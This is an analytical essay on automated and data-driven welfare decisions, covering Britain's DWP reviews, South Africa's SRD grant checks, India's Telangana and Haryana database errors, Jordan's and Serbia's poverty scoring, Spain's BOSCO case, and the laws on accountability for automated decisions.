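A review can be hard on people even when it finds a real mistake. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of Jane (not her real name), a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. A review that began in August 2024 ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, though a complaints body later found that the Department for Work and Pensions had given her wrong advice about her flat's service charges. She attempted suicide during this time, and her doctor warned the department that she was at risk.

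The department began another review less than three months after the first, although it is supposed to wait six months. It apologised, restarted the review in March 2026, finished it in May and began another on 12 November. Jane says that when she rang to complain, a member of staff told her she was getting "free money". The complaints body then upheld a second complaint, and the department told her that it would not review her claim again. The report does not indicate that an AI model selected her, but people selected by a model for these reviews could be treated the same way.

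*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, is based on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. It concludes that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Interviews with so few people can show how a procedure goes wrong, but not how often.

In November 2026 it emerged that the department was testing an AI model to select claims for these reviews. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The model's criteria are secret, so a claimant cannot find out what made her claim look suspicious. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had reported that the department had one model in use and four more in development or testing.

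But only weeks earlier, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023. The government replied on 22 October that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)).

That answer may be literally true. The advances model refers requests for an advance to an employee, who decides whether to pay. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct, and staff may find an honest mistake or nothing wrong. But the department describes the advances model as a way of preventing fraud, and someone who must hand over her bank statements may see little difference between a review and an investigation.

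Spencer had also asked how referrals and their outcomes differed between groups. The reply gave no figures, although the department had published such figures for the advances model 15 months earlier. Outsiders cannot judge whether the model now on trial selects cases accurately or fairly unless the department publishes the same figures for it, along with the results of a random sample of reviews.

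## People excluded by database checks in South Africa, India, Jordan and Serbia

The fraud-risk models in Rotterdam and Britain flagged people for officials to investigate. Other governments use database records to decide directly who gets a benefit. If a record shows that someone has a job, owns a car or is dead, the agency refuses or stops the benefit, often without checking the record. When the record is wrong, the person suffers an exclusion error. She gets no bill and usually faces no accusation, but she goes without money or food that the law entitles her to.

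### Applying for South Africa's distress grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. The government has kept extending it and now pays R370, about $23, to some 8 million people. The official food poverty line is R855 a month.

Since April 2022 people have only been able to apply for the grant online. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the social security agency, SASSA, checks each application. SASSA looks for the applicant's name in the records of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Home Affairs department. It also checks with the bank how much money came into the applicant's account that month, and refuses the grant if the total exceeds R624. If the bank's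 figure conflicts with the databases, SASSA uses the bank's figure. It repeats the checks every month.

The bank check counts deposits as income regardless of their purpose. Suppose a man has no income, and his sister pays R700 into his bank account for their mother's medicine. He spends all of it at the pharmacy, but the R700 still counts as his income and he loses that month's grant.

The government databases cause mistakes because they are out of date. Someone who lost a job last year may still appear as employed, and SASSA refuses the grant without finding out why they are listed. Both sides in the court case accepted that the databases were unreliable. The campaigners cited a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU and a Treasury team, which put the unemployment data at one to two years old and estimated that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 35 percent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million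 out of 13 million. The estimate was based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, not on a count of checked cases, and it predates the 2022 rules.

Applicants could appeal online within 90 days, but they could not submit new evidence, and the application form had let them supply very little. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said people lodge a million appeals a month and 99 percent fail. An appeal checked against the same databases will usually get the same result, so the failure rate is weak evidence that most of these people do not qualify.

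Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the new rules began. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital application process. The rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the online process cannot explain the whole drop. The government raised the limit to R624 that August, after another campaign group sued.

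### Why the High Court rejected the checks

South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to fulfil that right over time. In January 2025 Twala held that the vetting failed this test.

Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but said they had to be reasonable. Applicants for the country's other grants could get help at a SASSA office, and he saw no good reason to deny this help to people who were less likely than most to own a smartphone. The government had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow one from their chief. It had also said that applicants should keep their entries in its databases up to date, which he called absurd.

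He also found that the government was using the checks to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had too little to live on but budgeted for only 10.5 million, and it kept using records it knew were wrong. This is strong evidence that officials tolerated the errors, but weaker evidence that they wanted them. His ruling did not depend on the government's motive, because he also held that the checks were unreasonable in themselves.

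Twala ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and to consider new evidence on appeal. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the R700 for medicine. He told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. He also declared the database and bank checks invalid, which would leave SASSA with little more than the applicant's declaration and answers to a questionnaire.

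This last part is the most open to challenge. The Treasury had warned that without the bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone. The campaigners had proposed a narrower order, under which SASSA would stop relying on the bank check only until it had fixed the check's faults. Twala chose the broader order without explaining why the narrower one was inadequate.

### The government's appeal

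The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that Twala had not properly considered the public finances and had intruded on decisions that belong to the government. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that he put the cost of expanding the grant at up to R139 billion a year. In its written papers, the Treasury said Twala had wrongly treated the grant as a general remedy for poverty, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

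The R139 billion figure depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise. Correcting mistakes under the existing rules would cost much less. If 4.5 million people were still wrongly excluded, paying each of them R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year, compared with a budget of R33.6 billion in 2024–25. The government therefore has a financial reason to leave the errors uncorrected, whatever it intended when it designed the checks.

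Herman van Eeden, representing SASSA and the social development department, said the system held about 15 million people and that having officials process them would cause "administrative paralysis". He conceded that outdated records could exclude people wrongly, but said those people could appeal and have the records corrected. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office. The government pointed to its self-help kiosks, but Brickhill said SASSA had only piloted them at some offices. He added that the order would not require SASSA to abandon its online system, since only the minority who could not use it would need to apply in person.

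As of 25 November 2026, the court had not ruled, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and delayed its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Telangana's mistaken matches

South Africa's databases often held old facts about the right person. In the Indian state of Telangana, software attached facts to the wrong one.

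India's food security law lets poor families buy grain very cheaply. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, used to buy rice for one rupee a kilo when the market price was about 40. The state cancelled her family's ration card in 2016. In 2021 it rejected her application for a new one because her husband, who was then still alive, supposedly owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, and the software had wrongly matched him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, as the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports.

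The software, Samagra Vedika, combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique, called entity resolution. Clerks spell the same name in different ways, so the software cannot just look for identical entries. It first groups records that look broadly alike, then compares them in pairs, apparently on name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. It scores how likely each pair is to describe one person, and if the score passes a threshold, it treats both records as that person's.

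Whoever sets that threshold has to weigh missed matches against false ones. Lowering it helps the software find more cars that families have hidden, but also links more families to cars that belong to someone else. The state loses some subsidised rice when the software misses a match, while a false match can leave a family short of food. Amnesty International argues that a government which has bought such a system to save money will be tempted to accept more false matches. When Telangana's officials presented the system to the World Bank, they began with the money it saved and mentioned false accusations only much later.

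Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often accepted its result. A charity helped Bee trace the car's registration number to its real owner. The officials admitted the mistake but still refused her, saying that her family earned too much, which was also untrue.

### Court-ordered checks in Telangana

The state of Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards without giving the holders a hearing. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered it to verify all of them in the field (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). According to Chowdhury's *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022), the judges told the state that it could not cancel a card before checking the facts. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view of welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

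By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 percent. It had previously said that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

The 7.5 percent is a rough guide to how many of the 1.9 million cancellations were wrong. People who still needed the grain were probably more likely to apply, which would make the rate too high for the whole group. But some people may have qualified when they lost their cards and no longer qualified years later, and others may never have heard of the checks. The software also can't have caused every cancellation, because the state only began piloting it for ration cards in 2016.

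The state's senior IT official, Jayesh Ranjan, said that the old inspections depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a serious argument for software, since officials had long diverted subsidies from India's welfare schemes. An inspector who visited Bee's three-room home, where 13 people lived, would probably not have believed that she owned a car, but he might have wanted a bribe. Finding out which method excluded more entitled people would require a similar recheck of cards that inspectors had refused. The American estimate that 44 percent of food stamp refusals are incorrect is a reason not to assume that officials would do better.

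Ranjan also said that the software now filtered out 95 percent of spurious applications, up from 84 percent, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. This figure doesn't measure how many genuine applications the software rejects, and even a system that rejected every application would filter out 100 percent of the spurious ones.

People who won in court did not necessarily get food. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court said that Maher Bee, another woman whom the software had wrongly listed as owning a car, was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued new ones. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024.

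### Pensioners recorded as dead

Haryana, another Indian state, had a much higher error rate with a similar system. It gives each family an identity number and uses linked records to decide who qualifies for benefits. In August 2023 its chief minister admitted that the state had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions because of these data and that 44,050 of the pensioners, or 70 percent, were entitled to their pensions.

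Some of the pensioners lost their pensions because the database recorded them as dead. The Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) describes how Dhuli Chand, aged 102, and his family went to government offices about ten times to show that he was alive. He finally rode to meet officials in a mock wedding procession, with a band and a placard, and got his pension back.

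Linked databases can make such a mistake hard to correct. Ram Chander and his wife persuaded officials to mark them as alive in the family database, but another database still listed him as dead, and their pensions took about six months to resume. Daya Kor lost her widow's pension because the records listed her nine-year-old granddaughter as having an income of 600,000 rupees a year. When her son tried to correct this, one office told him to get an income certificate, but he needed the family identity record to get one.

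The state did not say whether clerks had entered wrong data or the software had drawn wrong conclusions from the data. In either case, a visit or phone call before stopping the pension would have shown that many of the people listed as dead were alive.

### Poverty scores in Jordan and Serbia

An agency that uses a database to guess a poor family's income can exclude them even if the database has no mistakes. Many poor people work informally and have no payslips, so some governments estimate how poor a household is from its size, housing and possessions, a method called a proxy means test. Jordan's cash programme, Takaful, ranks households using a weighted set of these indicators.

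In this invented example, two families of five have the same low income, and the programme pays households that score 50 or less. The first family uses an old car to sell vegetables and heats a draughty flat with electricity.

| | Family with a car | Family without a car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 50 | 50 |
| Owns a car | +20 | 0 |
| High electricity use | +10 | 0 |
| Three children | −15 | −15 |
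| Total | 65 | 35 |

The family with the car gets nothing. Bismillah Bee could try to prove that she did not own a car, but this family does own one, so correcting the record will not help. If they sell the car, their score falls to 45 and they qualify, but they can no longer sell vegetables.

Supporters of poverty targeting, including the World Bank, argue that a limited budget does more good if it goes to the poorest people, because dividing it among everyone would leave each household with less. This is a good reason to target help, but it does not show that a particular formula finds the poorest households. A programme could test its formula by measuring what a random sample of households spend and comparing this with their scores. It could then see how many poor families the formula misses, and whether a simpler rule, such as paying every family with young children, would miss fewer.

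Serbia's Social Card register links data about welfare recipients and alerts welfare offices to apparent changes in their circumstances. Amnesty International says that the government introduced it without adequate safeguards, and that it widened existing discrimination and created new barriers for people claiming support. Serbia and Jordan, unlike Telangana, built their registers without machine learning, so simpler technology did not prevent these problems. An alert does little harm if a social worker asks the recipient about it before changing anything, but a family can lose its income if the office treats the alert as proof.

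### Why wrongful exclusion is hard to see

Each Robodebt notice stated a sum of money, and the department had a list of everyone it had billed, so a court could add up the unlawful debts. There is no such list of South Africans who could not apply because they had no phone. SASSA does have records of the people it refused, but the record of someone wrongly refused looks the same as that of someone who did not qualify.

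The savings are much easier to see. Telangana at first called everyone it had removed a fraudulent claimant and counted the money it no longer spent on them as a success. South Africa's Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023–24 because approvals had fallen. The government then argued in court that it had never exceeded the budget and had turned nobody away for lack of money. Twala replied that the money had lasted because the checks kept eligible people out.

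An agency can find these errors by visiting a random sample of the people it has refused, much as fraud investigators can check a random sample of those it pays. This would miss people who never applied, and finding them would require a household survey. Brickhill told the appeal court that a government which cannot afford to pay everyone who qualifies should tighten the criteria openly. More people might then lose the grant, but they would know why, and voters could see what the government had decided.

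## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

Voters can punish a government that openly tightens the criteria for a grant, but it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a criterion that nobody seems to have chosen. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires someone who must explain the decision, a body that can question them, and possible consequences. Each of these can be missing for a different reason, so no single remedy works in every case.

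### Responsibility spread over many people

Suppose Rosa's agency starts treating a shared address in the vehicle register as proof that two people are a couple. The minister had approved a plan to check claimants' households against existing records. A government lawyer had correctly told officials that they could consult the vehicle register, and a manager had then listed it as a source of evidence. The contractor's programmer needed a yes or a no, so he wrote a rule that two adults at one address are a couple. An officer sent Rosa the letter that the software produced. Each can defend their own part, and none of them decided that a vehicle registration proves a relationship.

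When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to establish who is responsible for it, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. The organisation can answer as a whole, the person at the top can answer for everyone below, every member can answer for the whole group, or each person can answer for their own contribution. Australia's government answered as an organisation when it settled the Robodebt class action, and in the Netherlands those at the top answered when the cabinet resigned. Australia's anti-corruption commission examined individual contributions and made findings against two officials almost three years after the Royal Commission reported.

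Holding the organisation responsible is usually the best way to compensate the people harmed, because a court only has to find that the agency acted unlawfully and need not decide which official was to blame. But taxpayers then pay, and the people who designed the system may lose nothing. A minister is easy to identify, but can often say that officials never mentioned the problem. Judging individuals is fairest in principle, but requires good evidence of who knew what.

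An agency could make this easier by having one named senior official approve every rule its software applies, with the legal advice attached. In Rosa's case, that official would have had to approve a rule that treats a shared address as proof that two people are a couple, and might have noticed the mistake. A signature would not stop an official willing to mislead colleagues, as happened in Robodebt, but it would make the deception easier to trace.

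### Blame that falls on the last person

When responsibility is spread this widely, people may blame whoever was closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But blaming a human operator who had little control over the technology protects the technology's reputation instead of a person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic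 problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the control room's designers and from managers who had ignored recurring trouble with blocked filters.

She chose her cases, all accidents, to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often this happens. The case of the Detroit police detective whose department disciplined him over a mistaken facial recognition match fits the idea well. The benefit scandals fit less well, because front-line staff seldom took the blame. In Michigan and Australia, the software often acted without any official who could have been blamed.

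In Michigan and South Africa, much of the blame fell on the claimants. Michigan treated people who missed a questionnaire as fraudsters, and South Africa's government told applicants to keep its own databases up to date. The claimants had even less control over the system than the operators at Three Mile Island. Human oversight of such software is often weak, so adding an official to approve its decisions could simply give the agency someone else to blame. A fair inquiry would ask whether that official had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

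### Secret rules and Spain's BOSCO ruling

The Dutch and Swedish governments defended keeping their systems secret by saying that people would use the details to evade fraud checks. That may justify withholding the exact weight given to a factor that a fraudster could easily change, but it does not justify withholding error rates, which are almost useless to a fraudster. The argument also fails for software that decides who qualifies for a benefit, because people are supposed to know those criteria.

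Electricity suppliers in Spain use software called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on the bill. It rejected some customers who qualified, according to *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) by Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government. Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. Civio also blamed the complicated application process and poor information about refusals, so the figure does not show how many people the software turned away.

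Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release technical documents and test results, but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that an attacker could use it to reach applicants' tax records or information about disability and domestic violence. It also said the software was only a tool, because a court could still check whether each decision was lawful.

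In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The judges gave little weight to the intellectual property claim, because the state had written the program for a public purpose and was not competing with anyone. They accepted that disclosure increases the security risk, but pointed out that this is true of any program, so if it justified a refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code. They also noted that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The government could still set conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on.

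The strongest part of the ruling is the Tribunal Supremo's response to the argument that BOSCO was only a tool. Spanish law requires an agency to give reasons for its decisions. The court held that when software decides, those reasons are in the parameters of its code, and that no independent authority existed to check them. A court that reviews a single refusal may never learn that the same line of code caused thousands of others.

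Civio won its case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after asking for it. It has also counted 1,266 decisions by transparency bodies that Spanish authorities had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025. Civio had exposed BOSCO's errors in 2019 without the code, which supports Citron's emphasis on testing software with cases whose correct answers are known.

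Suppliers' secrets can cause the same problem. In Idaho, claimants could not use a scoring booklet because its publisher held rights over it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an understandable explanation of how a credit agency had used her data, after a mobile phone company refused her a contract because of her credit score. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

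### Appeals that leave the system running

A tribunal that restores one person's benefit usually cannot make the agency reopen similar cases. The agency may even prefer to accept the loss without drawing attention to it. Australia's government did not challenge the tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging, so no higher court had to rule on the practice until Deanna Amato sued. The unchallenged decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept issuing debts to others.

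Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal can send a case that raises a wider issue to a special panel, and its members must take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases. That should make rulings more consistent and harder for a department to overlook, but the change does not require the department to look for everyone else who received the same kind of bill.

An agency can also treat successful appeals as evidence about its system. Michigan lost many appeals, for instance, which gave it a strong reason to check a random sample of its other fraud findings.

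### People who never learn that a model was used

Appeals don't help people who don't know there is anything to appeal against. A letter asking for bank statements looks the same whether a model, a tip-off or chance selected the recipient. If an officer finds a mistake in the statements and demands money, the recipient may appeal against the demand, but the appeal will concern the mistake and probably not whether the model was right to select them.

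If the officer finds nothing wrong, Rosa has no decision to appeal. The people a risk model wrongly flags are therefore the least likely to challenge it before a tribunal, even though their cases are the best evidence of its faults. Judges mostly see cases where investigators found something, which could easily make the model look more accurate than it is.

Telling each person that a model selected them would help, but few people can tell from their own case whether they were unlucky or the model is biased. Researchers need totals for each group, such as how many people the model flagged and how many of those people had done nothing wrong.

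### How the main cases ended

| System | Who exposed the fault | How long it ran | Who received money | Who faced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's benefits software | Press, state auditors | Wrong rules from 2004 to at least 2007 | Federal government: $9.4 million | None known |
| Indiana's contract with IBM | Claimants, federal officials | 2006 to 2009 | The state | IBM: damages |
| Idaho's care budgets | Claimants' lawyers | 2011 to a 2016 ruling | Claimants' lawyers: fees | None known |
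| Michigan's MiDAS | Claimants, state auditors | 2013 to 2015 (automatic findings) | About 3,000 people: $20 million, besides refunds | Agency director: moved to another post |
| Australia's Robodebt | Claimants, press | 2015 to 2019 | Claimants: refunds, A$112 million and A$475 million | Two retired officials: corruption findings, no prosecution |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, ombudsman | Risk model from 2013; full repayment rule until 2019 | Recognised parents: at least €30,000 each | Tax authority: fines; cabinet resigned |
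| Rotterdam's fraud model | Auditors, journalists | 2017 to 2021 | None known | None known |
| Spain's BOSCO | Civio | In use by 2018 | None known | None known |
| Telangana's ration card checks | Claimants, journalists | From 2016 | None known; 15,471 applications approved on review | None known |
| South Africa's grant checks | Campaigners, researchers | From 2022; appeal pending | None known | None known |

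Outsiders made most of these faults public, although officials had often known about them. Agencies may correct themselves more often than these cases suggest, because a system seldom becomes well known enough to appear in such a table when the agency finds a mistake early and fixes it.

Compensation mostly went to people the government had billed, because a bill shows what the government owes them. People who went without food or an electricity discount usually got, at most, a chance to apply again.

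Individuals were rarely sanctioned. That is less troubling where the mistakes were honest, but in Australia even a finding of serious corrupt conduct led to no prosecution.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It covers simple rule engines as well as statistical models. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

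The last exception matters most for public agencies. Dutch law, for instance, permits automated decisions that a public task requires, such as sending out a speeding fine, unless they involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Article 22 makes legislators take responsibility for automation, but they can still authorise a bad rule.

The word "solely" looked like an easy way around the article. In the case that tested it, a lender refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. But the lender could not explain the score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted her data. If both positions had been accepted, nobody would have had to justify the refusal.

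The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Austrian employment service's case shows the limit of this judgment, because the agency eventually won by persuading a court that its advisers would really decide. Agencies have an incentive to describe their staff as independent, and the person affected can rarely check how often staff depart from the score.

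### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes a system as high-risk if it assesses whether people should receive, keep or repay essential public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to use suitable data, test the systems and document how they work. An agency will have to assess a system's likely effect on people's rights before using it, have competent staff oversee it, keep its logs, and tell people that it is using the system on them.

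These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. People also have a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but they probably can't use it before then, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk start on the same date.

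Systems already in use have longer to comply. The duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If Rosa's agency launched a model in November 2027 and left its design alone, it would have until that date, over two and a half years longer than an agency that launched the same model a month later. This gives agencies a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the system.

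The Act may also not cover the kind of software that has done much of the known harm. It excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not apply to systems like Robodebt or BOSCO. The boundary is unclear because the July amendments list expert systems, which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, as a type of AI. An agency could also argue that a model that only selects people for investigation does not assess their eligibility, because the investigator does that.

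One amendment should help with testing for bias, though it does not require agencies to test. Agencies that use AI may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity if they have no other effective way to detect bias, but they must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions without human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Under the act, human involvement must be meaningful, so approval by an employee who approves everything without looking does not qualify.

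Under the old rule, an organisation needed a specific justification before automating a decision. Now the main protection comes after the decision and depends on the person objecting. That may work for someone who is refused a loan and can apply elsewhere, but someone who lives on a benefit needs a mistake corrected before the payment stops, as the US Supreme Court recognised in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

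Australia has changed several laws since Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and companies covered by its privacy law must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help staff to make. But a claimant cannot learn from these general descriptions whether a program was used in her case. The Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024.

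By contrast, another Australian law, passed in late 2025, retrospectively validated benefit calculations that had been unlawful. For years, when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, the welfare department had divided people's pay evenly over the days of the pay period. This was less crude than averaging over a year, but the law did not allow it before December 2020. The 2025 law also set up a payment scheme, with payments of up to A$600. Recalculating decades of cases from old payslips would have been very difficult. Even so, the government had applied an unlawful formula and was able to have the law changed to fit it, which claimants cannot do.

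In the United States, the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's rules on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. The new rules gave agencies a year to bring "high-impact" systems, including many that affect access to benefits, up to minimum standards or stop using them. The standards include testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies can grant themselves waivers, and the standards no longer include a duty to notify people adversely affected by an AI system.

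These rules cover systems that federal agencies use themselves. States run Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment benefits day to day, so the rules would not have applied to the systems in Colorado, Indiana, Arkansas, Idaho or Michigan. People in those states still depend mainly on the constitutional right to due process, the statutes for each programme, and state law.

### What registers, assessments, audits and lawsuits have caught

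None of the faults in the table came to light because someone read a public register of algorithms, but most of the systems are older than the registers, so this is not quite a fair test of them. Journalists can use a register to work out what to ask for, which would have helped Lighthouse Reports when it sent more than 100 requests in a dozen countries. But a register is less useful when entries are missing or incomplete. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to offer parents help but left it out of the national register, and the British government's description of its model for benefit advances omits details in 17 places. Civio wants Spain to have a compulsory register, which would deal with the problem of missing entries.

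Impact assessments have caught faults when they included tests on real data and somebody was willing to act on the results, but an agency that has already paid for a system is an unreliable judge of whether to use it. Amsterdam found bias in tests before its model had affected anyone, found more in a pilot, and then abandoned the model. Britain's internal analysis also found large differences between groups, but the model stayed in use, and the public learned of the findings through a freedom of information request. Rotterdam wrote a script to check for bias but did not run it.

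Independent auditors have a better record. They found errors in most of the Colorado food stamp applications they sampled, and found that few of Michigan's fraud findings were upheld on appeal. They can demand files that an agency would not show a journalist, but they usually cannot force the agency to change anything, and they rely on what its officials tell them. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, was misled by an official about its legal basis, and published a report that did not settle whether income averaging was lawful. A report like that can be worse than none, because an agency can cite it as an endorsement, as the department did.

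Collective lawsuits have done the most to force governments to disclose how a system works or stop using it. They made Idaho reveal its formula, ended SyRI and won money for people in Michigan and Australia. A group can afford experts that one claimant could not, and a court can order a government to answer. The main drawback is that these lawsuits are slow. Grant Bauserman waited more than nine years after his fraud notice for a judge to approve the Michigan settlement. Settlements also leave questions open, as in Australia, where no court tried the allegation that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. A legal victory can also change little if the government delays carrying out the judgment, as in Spain.

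Auditors and litigants complement each other. An auditor can check a system before anyone realises it has harmed them, and litigants can use the auditor's findings to get an order that the auditor has no power to make.

### The case that software is easier to hold to account

Automation does not in itself destroy accountability. An official who dislikes single mothers may leave no record of it, and each of her decisions may look lawful on its own. Software applies an explicit rule or a stored model, which an outsider can run again on the same facts. Outsiders could test Rotterdam's model by changing the recorded sex of every man in the data to female, but nobody can rerun a caseworker's past decisions in this way.

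*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) argues that when officials tailor decisions to each case, auditors have no common standard to check them against. It suggests that AI could make decisions more consistent and easier to trace, and give managers better oversight, while leaving difficult cases to officials' judgement. The paper is mainly conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. It also lists fragmented responsibility among the risks. Even a detailed record can omit important information, as with the Dutch software that hid how much discretion officials had used.

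The best evidence for the argument comes from the scandals. Australia could identify about 433,000 people with unlawful debts because its software had treated them all the same way. Michigan could review more than 60,000 fraud findings. If hundreds of officials had each estimated people's earnings by their own methods, most of those mistakes would have stayed hidden in separate files. In Lipsky's day, nobody in New York could count the eligible mothers who had given up at the welfare office.

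These advantages depend on how an agency builds its software. Colorado's system kept no record of the rules behind each decision, and Dutch officials sometimes could not delete a code they knew was wrong. To trace a mistake, an agency needs to keep every version of its rules and record which version it used in each case, much like the audit trails Citron proposed. If it uses a model that keeps adjusting itself, it also needs a copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision.

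Correcting the software protects people who claim later, but does nothing for those it has already refused. The agency also has to go back to those people, and it can do so without waiting for them to complain, because it has a record of them. Telangana had a record of the ration cards it had cancelled, but three months after India's Supreme Court told it to verify them all, it had processed applications for only about a tenth of them.
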